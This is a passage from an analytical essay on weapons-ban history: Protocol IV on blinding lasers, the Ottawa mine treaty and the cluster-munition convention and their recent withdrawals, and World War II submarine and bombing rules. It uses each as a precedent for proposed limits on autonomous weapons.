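The ban was this narrow because armies already depended on lasers that could blind. Haystead lists one common type of tank rangefinder as hazardous to the naked eye at 4 miles, and at 16 miles to someone using eightfold magnification. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war-crimes charges. Britain said a broader ban would force it to restrict ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany objected that the conference should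 worry about the victims of blinding rather than potential defendants. The final text made governments, rather than individual soldiers, responsible for taking precautions. At a 2022 webinar held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Matheson said the limited scope had helped convince some reluctant states.

### Did stigma or low value end the programs?

Even after Perry's announcement, the Army intended to go ahead with the LCMS, arguing that it was designed to attack optics rather than eyes. On October 5 Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered it to stop. General Ronald Griffith agreed the same day but insisted that the program was "fully consistent" with policy and the law of war, according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). So there is a record of civilian leaders refusing a weapon that the Army wanted, and that kind of record is missing for gas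 in the Pacific war.

The grounds for the refusal are less clear. White mentioned only "a variety of reasons." The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said Perry wanted the United States to take the lead by renouncing lasers intentionally designed to blind people. But The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that Bacon also said the weapon had little real value and its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else. Two years later an Army manager, John Gresham, told Haystead that public stigma had ended the LCMS. Both men had an interest in the explanations they gave. The Pentagon had spent $23 million on the weapon and was under pressure from campaigners, so it had reason to say it was giving up nothing useful. Gresham, as an Army manager, had reason to blame outsiders rather than the design.

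Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, gave both explanations. He said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The second claim is open to doubt. Arkin reports that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small, light laser systems, though these may not have called for blinding.

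Stingray is a better test because it was mounted on an armored vehicle, so weight was not a problem. Its designers meant it to find and disable the optics of enemy weapons, which Protocol IV allows. Yet by 1997 the Army's training command was letting units use it only to find optics. The successor to the LCMS also kept the detection function and dropped the attack function, and the Army planned to buy 249 of these systems. In both cases the Army restricted itself more than the law required. Stingray's uncertain funding does not explain why units that had a working system were not allowed to disable optics with it.

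Other programs ended for more ordinary reasons. Coronet Prince, an Air Force pod for disabling the guidance systems of air defenses, lost its funding after flight tests in 1989, and its manager said eye-safety rules never affected it. The US Special Operations Command withdrew the handheld Dazer before Perry's announcement and denied that the two were directly connected, according to the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden*. Human Rights Watch cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. American forces took Stingray and Dazer to the Gulf War in 1991 but never used them. Arkin says commanders worried about the dangers and the lack of a policy. In Somalia in 1995, General Anthony Zinni forbade his troops to dazzle anyone with their experimental lasers. Marines instead scared off a crowd by shining one on a man's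 chest.

The practical case also depends on the alternatives. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can often shoot him or call in artillery. Dazzlers, which blind temporarily, are another substitute, and Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, cites their use by American forces in Iraq. They looked less promising in the 1990s. Myron Wolbarsht, a Duke University specialist in eyes and lasers, told Haystead that temporary blinding takes nearly as much energy as permanent blinding, so a laser could do it reliably only at night and under controlled conditions. Blinding lasers also had an advantage over bullets and shells, because goggles that stopped every likely wavelength would have left soldiers barely able to see. Red Cross studies estimated that serious eye damage could account for a quarter to half of all casualties if blinding became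 common. States gave up a weapon that had some value but probably would not have decided battles.

Fear of other countries' lasers also contributed to the ban. The Red Cross said a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at its 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to CCW delegates, argues that this reasoning helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The Pentagon likewise said it hoped to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon." This motive is distinct from moral revulsion, and it makes sense only if blinding lasers worked.

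Stigma still best explains the timing, since White canceled the LCMS five weeks after the Army awarded the contract and nothing about the weapon had changed. The weapon's modest value helps explain why the Pentagon was willing to give it up.

### Compliance and today's lasers

UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 parties to the protocol as of March 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* shows that China ratified it in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States only in 2009, although President Clinton had said much earlier that his government would comply. Iran and North Korea have not joined the CCW itself.

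Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in war. Scharre and Lamberth likewise found in a 2022 study for CNAS that nobody had fielded them, although many armed forces had the technical ability to do so.

Much of this record rests on an absence of reported cases. The protocol has no inspections, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said at the UN webinar that fear of reopening negotiations had made it hard for CCW members to discuss its operation in depth. Outsiders also find it hard to tell what a laser was designed to do. Human Rights Watch's *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had canceled several programs but seemed to be turning others into dazzlers "with just a less apparent blinding attribute."

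Dazzling has continued. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser, an injury the protocol does not cover. Armed forces now want much more powerful lasers, mainly to burn through drones and missiles. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines whether one such laser complies with the ban. A laser that can damage an aircraft can also blind a person, so compliance depends on whether its designers intended it to blind people.

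### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch argues in a memorandum that states should ban autonomous weapons as they banned blinding lasers. In both debates, critics said the weapon offended public conscience, would endanger civilians, would spread to repressive governments and terrorists, and had an unclear status under existing law. The group also answers the worry that a ban would hold back useful technology by pointing out that, after the 1995 ban, armies kept using lasers to guide weapons and surgeons came to use them routinely to correct eyesight.

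The organization concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it considers this a reason to ban them sooner. Crootof thinks it is a reason for states to refuse a ban. The history of the LCMS favors Crootof's view, because the Pentagon gave up only one function of one class of lasers and kept every laser it called vital. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any person and work where no person would survive, and a government that renounced them would have no fallback equivalent to the dazzler. The obvious substitute, a remotely piloted drone, cannot replace them when the enemy jams its radio link.

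Delegates in 1995 could also write their rule around a specific injury. They argued for days about how to define blindness, but they all knew what they were trying to prevent. A person killed by an autonomous weapon has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone, which is why Ukrainian investigators had to rely on the software in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. States have not agreed on what distinguishes the weapons campaigners want to ban from the missile defenses navies have used for decades.

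A ban on autonomous weapons would also come later in their development. Both sides in Ukraine already field drones that recognize targets, whereas nobody had built a production model of the LCMS when White stopped it. The United States dropped its objections to the laser ban in 1995, but Russia refused in November 2026 to let the CCW "negotiate" on autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

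Two features of the laser ban may still be useful to campaigners. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans last better when they address what a weapon is for, because nobody can predict the technical details. Protocol IV did this, and a rule against autonomous weapons designed to attack people could too. The ban has also lasted three decades without inspections. But a state that cheated would have gained a weapon only somewhat better than its legal alternatives. Secretly keeping autonomous target selection could be worth far more, especially to an army whose drones keep losing contact with their pilots.

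## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans on weapons that armies still wanted

Antipersonnel mines were standard military equipment when states agreed to ban them in 1997, and so were cluster munitions when states agreed to ban them in 2008. No army depended on blinding lasers when states banned those. The mine and cluster munition treaties are therefore the hardest test of the claim that states ban only weapons they have no use for.

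An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. Mines let a small force hold a long front, so they appeal to armies that expect an invasion. The US Department of War (2025), also known as the Department of Defense, argued in a policy memo that mines stop an enemy from outflanking defenders and push attackers into places where American firepower can hit them, with fewer soldiers and less ammunition. Cluster munitions are shells, rockets, missiles or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions. One American M26 rocket carries 644 of them. Armies use cluster munitions against troops and vehicles spread over an area that would take many ordinary shells to cover.

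Both weapons keep killing people after the fighting ends. Mines stay where soldiers laid them, and many submunitions fail to explode on landing and then act like mines.

Some experts thought armies overrated mines. A 1996 study for the Red Cross reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found that antipersonnel mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. The US military disagreed, especially about Korea, where it counted on mines to slow a North Korean attack.

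### How states got around the veto

In May 1996 the members of the CCW, who decide by consensus, tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one among themselves and sign it in Ottawa by the end of 1997. They settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. That December, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty.

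The ban on cluster munitions came about in much the same way. In 2006, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Both treaties forbid using, making, storing and transferring the weapons, and require members to destroy their stocks and clear contaminated land.

Negotiating without the objectors quickly produced strict treaties on both weapons, but many of the largest military powers never signed them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas have joined neither.

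Two details of the drafting bear on autonomous weapons. The mine treaty covers only mines that the victim sets off. A mine that a soldier detonates by remote control is legal because a person chooses the moment and the target. The cluster convention exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself if it fails to explode. Such submunitions select their targets without further human action, and states treated them more leniently, in a treaty meant to protect civilians, than weapons that scatter explosives blindly.

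### What members did

Members of the cluster munitions convention have largely kept their promises. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. No member has declared stocks left to destroy, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). At least 15 countries once exported cluster munitions to at least 60 others, but no member is known to have exported any since the convention took effect in August 2010, apart from permitted transfers. No member is confirmed to have used or produced them since joining. The campaign that promoted the ban also monitors compliance, so it has an interest in showing success, though it readily reports bad news.

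Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but in recent years monitors have listed about a dozen as producers.

The record on casualties is less clear. Monitors recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. In 2025 they recorded 6,929, or 19 a day, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Common Dreams gives a total of 165,724 from the treaty's start in 1999 to the 2025 monitoring report, or roughly 6,400 a year, so 2025 was worse than an average year under the treaty.

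These totals are a poor guide to whether governments that joined the treaty gave up mines, because they mostly rise and fall with wars, many of them in countries outside the treaty. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, accounted for half of the casualties in 2025. Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it both lay mines, while many of Syria's victims were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The totals also include victims of mines made by rebels and of unexploded shells.

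Casualties from cluster munitions are even more concentrated. Monitors counted 1,063 in 2025, one of their highest annual totals, with at least 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946, all in Myanmar and Ukraine, neither of which belongs to the convention. Leftover submunitions caused the other 117.

Clearing mines has reduced harm whether or not armies have changed how they fight. By December 2025, 31 members of the mine treaty had finished clearing their land, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025). Members still missed their goal of a mine-free world by 2025. Teams cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines that year, according to the demining charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At least 65 countries and other areas still have known or suspected minefields.

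### What happened outside the treaties

The United States, the most closely watched nonmember, acted somewhat like a member for years. It banned exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992 and, according to CBS News, last used them in 2002, in Afghanistan. In June 2014 it said it would stop producing or buying them and would look for a way to join the treaty. Just Security noted that the announcement came on the last day of a treaty review conference. On cluster munitions, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the armed forces in 2008, within weeks of the Dublin meeting, to stop using, by the end of 2018, any types that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Congress has restricted exports since 2009.

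The treaties cannot have caused all of this restraint. The United States banned mine exports five years before the Ottawa Convention, although campaigners were already at work, and its forces had other ways to fight in Iraq and Afghanistan. The timing of the 2008 and 2014 decisions is better evidence that the treaties had an influence. A government that has refused to sign a popular treaty comes under pressure to offer something instead, and a conference gives it a deadline.

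Gates's order also shows how weak that influence can be. The Pentagon accepted the goal when it expected to have replacements by the 2018 deadline, then dropped the deadline in November 2017 because it did not have enough of them.

Other nonmembers also held back for a time. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but Israel resumed production under a three-year contract it signed with the Pentagon in September 2025. Turkey had long said it would neither use nor transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show*. But in 2026 it sought American permission to send its stocks to Ukraine.

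Production has spread, too. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) found evidence of new production in four countries. A year later, the coalition's researchers found such evidence in nine, including Poland, Romania, India and China. Some of the increase may come from better information, but Israel's change of course is well documented. Two nonmembers, Thailand and Iran, have also used cluster munitions, Thailand in a border conflict with Cambodia in 2025 and Iran against Israel in 2026.

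The ban on cluster munitions still has wide diplomatic support. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 nonmembers, voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution backing the cluster convention. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time. But voting for the resolution commits a government to almost nothing, so production and transfers are better evidence of what nonmembers will give up.

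### The reversal since 2023

In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, starting with some in an $800 million aid package (Ukrinform, *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions*). President Biden explained that Ukraine was running out of ammunition and that American stocks of ordinary shells were low. US law restricted the export of cluster munitions, but it let him bypass the restriction by declaring the aid vital to US security. By October 2024 his administration had made at least seven such transfers without disclosing the quantities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026).

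A cluster shell becomes much more attractive when an army has too few ordinary shells. Turkey's proposed $256 million deal with Ukraine shows how differently two armies can value the same weapon. Most of the munitions in the deal are 47,000 artillery shells of a type that the United States retired in 1994 along with the guns that fired them. Together with the rockets and missiles in the package, they hold more than 10 million submunitions, equal to about 6% of all those that members of the convention have destroyed. According to the notice in the Congressional Record (2026), Turkey wants to get rid of old weapons and spend its money on modern ones, while Ukraine wants more firepower against the Russian invasion. Congress let its 15-day period for objections pass, and the two countries were still negotiating afterward, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive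 US arms sale to Ukraine*.

Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on March 6, 2025. Its government argued that Russia's war had made the region more dangerous and that Lithuania should not deny itself a weapon that could help defend the country. Lithuania had reported having no cluster munitions, so leaving gave it the option to acquire them but no immediate military benefit.

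Five countries then left the mine treaty. Their withdrawals took effect six months after each gave formal notice: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. UN News (2025) reports that they cited the change in regional security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had said in March 2025 that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Common Dreams reports that Poland plans to produce mines.

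Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. It announced a withdrawal on June 29, 2025, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025), and military analysts said mines could help slow Russian advances. Ukraine then told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The other members rejected this in December, and their final report affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation," according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Monitors have since found that Ukraine uses antipersonnel mines. Russia, which never joined, has used them widely throughout the invasion.

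The United States helped make Ukraine's breach possible. In 2022 Biden limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, citing the harm to civilians. In November 2024 he made a "limited exception" to that policy and agreed to send some to Ukraine, which was still a member of the treaty.

On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the Pentagon's rules for carrying out Biden's landmine policy, which President Trump had already canceled. In his memo, Hegseth cited "one of the most dangerous security environments" in American history. He ordered a review within 90 days and set interim rules until he signs a new policy. Under those rules, regional commanders can authorize mines anywhere in the world in major wars or "other exceptional circumstances," and the armed forces may destroy only mines that are unsafe or do not work.

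Even so, the interim rules keep part of the older restraint. American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that disables them if self-destruction fails. According to the memo, this is in some respects stricter than the CCW's mine rules, which the United States has accepted. The limit addresses the lasting danger that made mines notorious, and it sacrifices little military usefulness because a mine that lasts a month can still stop an attack.

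This was the fourth change in American policy on antipersonnel mines since 2014. The first Trump administration had lifted Obama's limits in 2020 because, the White House said, they could put troops "at a severe disadvantage" in a war. Each president could undo the last one's limits with a memo, whereas a member of the mine treaty would have had to give formal notice and wait six months to withdraw. In April 2026, after reports that American aircraft had scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran, Human Rights Watch wrote a *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asking him to explain current policy. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so the reported use would not have violated it even if the United States had been a member.

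### Did the bans hold only where the threat was low?

All five countries that left the mine treaty border Russia. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, after years of treating mines as part of their border defenses, and Lithuania was the only one of the five that ever joined the cluster munitions convention. This pattern suggests that states that expected peace joined the treaties, states that expected a major war mostly stayed out, and a few joined or left when their expectations changed.

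But many members have fought wars without going back to mines. The latest monitoring report found new mine use by armed groups in 12 countries. Ten of these, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, belong to the treaty, and the report did not list any of their governments as new users. Several of these governments face insurgencies that threaten their hold on large areas. They may, however, have less use for mines than Finland does, since an army that has to patrol roads and win over villages gains little by mining those places.

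Norway is harder to explain this way, because it borders Russia and belongs to NATO but has stayed in both treaties. The border is short and far to the north, which probably makes mines less valuable there than in Poland or the Baltic states. Norway also hosted the final negotiations on the mine treaty and started the talks that led to the cluster convention, so it would lose more standing than most countries by leaving.

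The states that left seem to have had in mind an invasion by a much larger army across a land border. Mines are most useful in such a war, and a small country has few cheap substitutes for them. The withdrawals therefore fit an explanation based on mines' value over replacement better than one that only separates safe states from threatened ones.

The case for the norm is that it cut harm for a quarter of a century and that most members have remained. The mine treaty still has 162 members after the five exits, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) lists Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga as recent additions. The five states that left could have bought mines in secret, but they gave notice and waited for their withdrawals to take effect. This gives other members time to respond, which is a modest benefit of the treaty even when a state leaves.

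Destroying stocks also made it harder for countries to resume using mines. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty, and it now has to buy or build new ones before it can mine its border. The treaty turned a norm into a practical limit that outlasted Finland's commitment. The effect is temporary, because mines are cheap and simple to make. It would probably be weaker still for autonomous weapons if permitted and banned drones differed mainly in their software, which a government could delete and reinstall.

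These treaties show that states sometimes ban weapons they still find useful. Finland and Poland gave up anti-personnel mines and destroyed their stocks, then later decided they needed them. States have shown the least restraint where mines and cluster munitions had the largest advantage over the alternatives. Russia and Ukraine, two of the countries furthest along in bringing autonomous weapons into combat, are fighting the kind of war that led five states to leave the mine treaty.

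## Submarine and bombing rules that broke down in war

Between the world wars, diplomats drew up rules for submarines and bombers as well as for gas. States never agreed to give up submarines or bombers, so those rules limited how they could be used. Nearly every naval power accepted the submarine rule, but in the Second World War Germany abandoned it within weeks and Britain within months, and the United States never applied it. Britain and Germany kept to looser limits on bombing each other for less than a year. Obeying the rules for either weapon could get its crew killed.

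### What the submarine rule required

Under older naval law, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning but had to give a merchant ship the chance to stop and submit to a search. Before sinking a merchant ship, it had to make sure the crew was safe. A cruiser could do this at little risk.

Governments applied the same law to submarines in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and repeated the rule in a separate protocol on November 6, 1936. The English text appears in *Protokół dotyczący przepisów o akcji wojennej łodzi podwodnych*, published in Dziennik Ustaw, Poland's official law gazette. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Eleven governments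 signed the protocol, and Germany joined 17 days later. By July 1938, 37 countries had joined the original signatories, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament.

Submarines of the time survived by hiding. They had thin hulls and light guns, and when they surfaced, a merchant ship could ram them or radio for help. They also had no room for another ship's crew. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that an ordinary submarine alone could not provide a place of safety in the open sea. The rule therefore came close to banning submarine attacks on merchant ships far from land, which states had never openly agreed to. When Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, France and other countries refused.

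The rule had already failed once before the diplomats of the 1930s restated it. According to CNAS, German submarines, or U-boats, mostly gave warning in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, supposedly only for defense, and it secretly told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. A merchant ship might therefore shell a U-boat that surfaced to warn it. Germany alternated between restraint and surprise attacks until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks on merchant ships without warning. That helped bring the United States into the war. The later treaties did not make the rule any safer for submarines to follow.

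### How three navies abandoned it

On September 3, 1939, Hitler ordered all German ships, including submarines, to follow the law on merchant shipping. That evening a U-boat sank the British liner Athenia without warning, apparently because the U-boat's captain mistook it for a warship. Hitler responded by tightening the ban on attacking passenger ships.

His original order lasted about six weeks. Britain again armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made them part of the navy's warning system. On September 21, Germany allowed attacks on any ship sailing without lights in the English Channel. On October 1, Britain announced that it had ordered merchant ships to ram U-boats if possible. On October 17, Karl Doenitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning because the ships were likely to resist.

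The protocol's exception for ships that resisted gave Germany a legal argument for attacking British ships but not neutral ones, and its orders show that it knew this. *Orders (from Hitler) authorizing the treatment of Greek merchant ships near England* records that at the end of December, General Alfred Jodl passed on permission to attack any ship in the Bristol Channel without warning. According to a note in the margin, the attacks were to take place without witnesses so that Germany could deny them. On January 18, 1940, the navy let U-boats sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever Germany could blame a mine, but exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. By Price's test, which looks at whether violators hide or excuse what they do, the norm still had force, though it did little to protect neutrals that Germany had no reason to fear or court.

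In *Order for U-boat operations*, Doenitz (1940) also told crews to "have a care only for your own ship" and not to pick up survivors or worry about lifeboats, whatever the weather or the distance from land.

Britain followed the submarine rules for longer. In March 1940 The Spectator contrasted German methods with those of a British submarine that had given two German ships fifteen minutes' warning and time to launch their boats. On April 8 the Polish submarine Orzel, serving with the British, surfaced off southern Norway and gave the German ship Rio de Janeiro the same fifteen minutes before sinking it. The British submariner Hezlet recounts in *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II* that the survivors included German soldiers on their way to invade Norway. Norwegian torpedo boats arrived to rescue them.

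So submarines could sometimes obey the rule, at least near a coast and when the other ship didn't fight. But obeying it revealed their position. Two days earlier, the commander of Britain's submarines had told one of them not to give itself away by examining merchant ships, because it was waiting for an invasion fleet.

British submarines were already allowed to attack troop transports without warning, but they could seldom tell them from ordinary merchant ships. On the morning of April 9, the day Germany invaded Norway and Denmark, ministers agreed to let submarines sink any German ship on sight in most of the Skagerrak, the strait between the two countries, and in waters off the German coast. The order went out soon after noon, and at five o'clock the submarine Sunfish torpedoed the merchant ship Amasis. In June the Admiralty, in *Proposed Instructions for Aircraft and Submarines* (1940),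 asked the War Cabinet to extend the zone from northern Norway to the Straits of Dover and to cover any ship there, with exceptions for Swedish ports and for neutral voyages announced in advance. It cited the danger of invasion and the enemy's habit of disguising ships.

British restraint lasted seven months, while British submarines had few merchant ships to attack. It ended within hours once those ships were carrying an invasion force. Reprisal does not explain the timing, because Germany had been sinking British ships without warning since October.

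The United States had protested more loudly than anyone against unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on December 7, 1941, about four and a half hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the submarine officer Joel Holwitt, says the order reversed a principle dating to the country's founding. According to StrategyPage's *Execute against Japan*, another review of the book, Holwitt shows that Pearl Harbor was not the only reason for the decision. The speed of the order also suggests this, because a navy seldom reverses such a policy within hours unless it has already considered doing so.

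By 1946 the rule was still law, but no major navy had kept to it. At Nuremberg, Doenitz's lawyers argued that the submarine's safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship go. They declined to convict Doenitz over attacks on armed British merchant ships but found that he had broken the protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning and forbidding rescues. They left those violations out of his sentence, citing a British order to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had fought this way in the Pacific from the first day.

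### Limits on bombing

The limits on bombing were weaker to begin with. Negotiators drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923, but states never adopted them. The rules would have banned bombing meant to terrorize civilians. They would also have barred crews from attacking a military target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately, though they were more lenient near the front line. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously declared that aircrews must aim only at identifiable military targets and take care not to hit civilians nearby.

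When war broke out, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Polish cities anyway, arguing that Warsaw was defended. CNAS thinks it probably mattered more that Poland could hardly strike back. Hitler told his forces not to start an air war against Britain, which could strike back.

At first, British bombers attacked German warships by day. On December 18, 1939, 22 Wellington bombers reached the naval base at Wilhelmshaven, and 12 were lost, mostly to German fighters. After losses like these, Britain switched most of its long-range bombing to night. Germany did the same over Britain in the autumn of 1940.

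Darkness protected the crews but made it very hard to find a target. In August 1941 a British civil servant named David Butt compared photographs taken during night raids with the crews' reports. Of the crews who said they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was one in ten. A crew told to hit only a refinery or a rail yard would probably miss it at night, but flying by day would probably get them shot down.

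This inaccuracy also made it almost impossible for either side to show the other that it was holding back. In May 1940 a German raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,000 people, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began attacking oil, rail and industrial targets inside Germany, and many of the bombs fell on the surrounding cities. Hermann Göring, the German air force commander, still told his crews to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths. Hitler ordered attacks on Britain's air force and aircraft industry and reserved the decision on "terror attacks" in reprisal for himself. On August 24 German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised in a speech to eradicate British cities, and Germany began the Blitz, its bombing campaign against London and other cities.

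CNAS attributes the collapse to accident, miscalculation and emotion. I give more weight to inaccuracy. People on the ground could see where the bombs fell but not what the crews had been ordered to hit. Because both sides were bombing at night near cities, a raid was bound eventually to kill civilians by mistake and look deliberate. In February 1942 Britain stopped trying to limit its raids to military targets and ordered its bombers to focus on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

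CNAS also argues that Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use gas on them because "no gas" is a simple line and leaders could keep gas locked away. Bombers were in use every night, and a lost crew could break a rule against bombing cities by accident. This explanation works well for bombing but is less convincing for submarines, since the 1936 protocol was short and fairly precise, and Germany and Britain broke it by deliberate order.

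### Legro's comparison of submarines, bombing and gas

Jeffrey Legro, whose work on gas was discussed earlier, compared gas, submarines and bombing in the book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and the article *Which Norms Matter?* (1997). The comparison is valuable because the same governments treated the three rules very differently in the same war. Legro considers three explanations for the difference.

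One explanation for why some rules held and others didn't is the strength of the norm. Legro judges strength by how precise a rule is, how long it has lasted and survived violations, and how widely states accept it. By this measure the submarine rule was the strongest, the limits on bombing were the weakest, and the ban on gas fell in between. Strength doesn't explain why the submarine rule broke down first while the weaker ban on gas held for the whole war. It fits bombing better, where a weak rule did collapse.

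Another explanation is strategic advantage, the idea that a state breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than its enemy will. This fits Germany's submarine campaign, since Britain depended on imports by sea. It explains bombing poorly, because Germany had the stronger air force in 1940, but Britain was the first to extend the bombing to industrial targets in the other's homeland. It also poorly explains the restraint on gas, which held even though the balance of advantage shifted several times during the war.

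Legro's own explanation is organizational culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how it wins wars. This is close to what doctrine means here, but it also includes unwritten habits and loyalties. Germany's U-boat command had prepared for war on merchant shipping, while the British navy was built around battleships and paid less attention to submarines. The British air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force had trained mainly to support ground troops. Neither army favored gas. Culture is the best supported of the three explanations because it fits how both countries behaved with all three weapons.

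Hezlet offers some support for this account of the British navy. On the evening of April 9, 1940, the commander of the Home Fleet proposed leaving the waters off southern Norway mainly to submarines, because German aircraft made the area too dangerous for his ships. Hezlet calls this a "momentous change" in a navy that had seen submarines as auxiliaries or as a weapon for weaker powers. But the episode also shows how quickly war could change a navy's habits.

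Culture explains the American navy's behavior less well. It too was built around battleships, and its officers had regarded unrestricted submarine warfare as abhorrent in the First World War, so one would have expected it to hesitate. Strategic advantage explains its behavior better, because Japan was an island empire that relied on shipping for oil and food.

The main weakness of Legro's method is that it treats norms and culture as rival explanations, when each helps to shape the other. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies neglected gas partly because law and public opinion condemned it. If so, the norm explains some of what Legro attributes to culture. Military culture can also shape norms. *Most humane of all weapons*, a study of American air power, argues that US air officers already wanted precision bombing and borrowed the language of the norm against hitting civilians to justify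 it, rather than adopting it because that norm had grown stronger. In doing so they strengthened the norm but changed its meaning, so that careful targeting came to count for more than how many civilians died.

Culture is also hard to separate from strategic advantage. Germany's surface fleet was much weaker than Britain's, so Germany had good reason to build a submarine force to attack merchant shipping. If that force was eager to attack merchant ships in 1939, the reason could have been its culture or a sensible response to being weak at sea. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

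Even so, Legro's comparison suggests that wide acceptance and careful drafting are not enough to protect a rule. The submarine rule had both, but it required crews to give up the concealment that kept them alive. Britain still followed the rule for seven months, so the danger alone did not make it fail. It failed when there was also a target that seemed worth breaking the rule for.

### A parallel with human approval of attacks

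A rule that a person must approve each attack could fail in a similar way. The approval usually travels over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the link is jammed, an army that follows the rule has to abandon the attack, which gives the enemy another reason to jam. Britain similarly exploited the submarine rule by arming the ships that U-boats were supposed to approach on the surface.

However, a submarine captain who obeyed the rule risked his whole crew, while a pilot who loses contact usually loses only a cheap drone. The loss may be more serious for soldiers who were relying on that drone to stop an attack. Armies also have ways to keep the link, such as controlling the drone through a fiber-optic cable, whereas no submarine in 1939 had room to take a merchant crew aboard.

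Whether a pilot can comply also depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule lets a person choose the target and leave the final approach to terminal guidance, a pilot can often comply even when jamming cuts the link near the target. A rule that requires a working link until impact would be much closer to the 1936 protocol.

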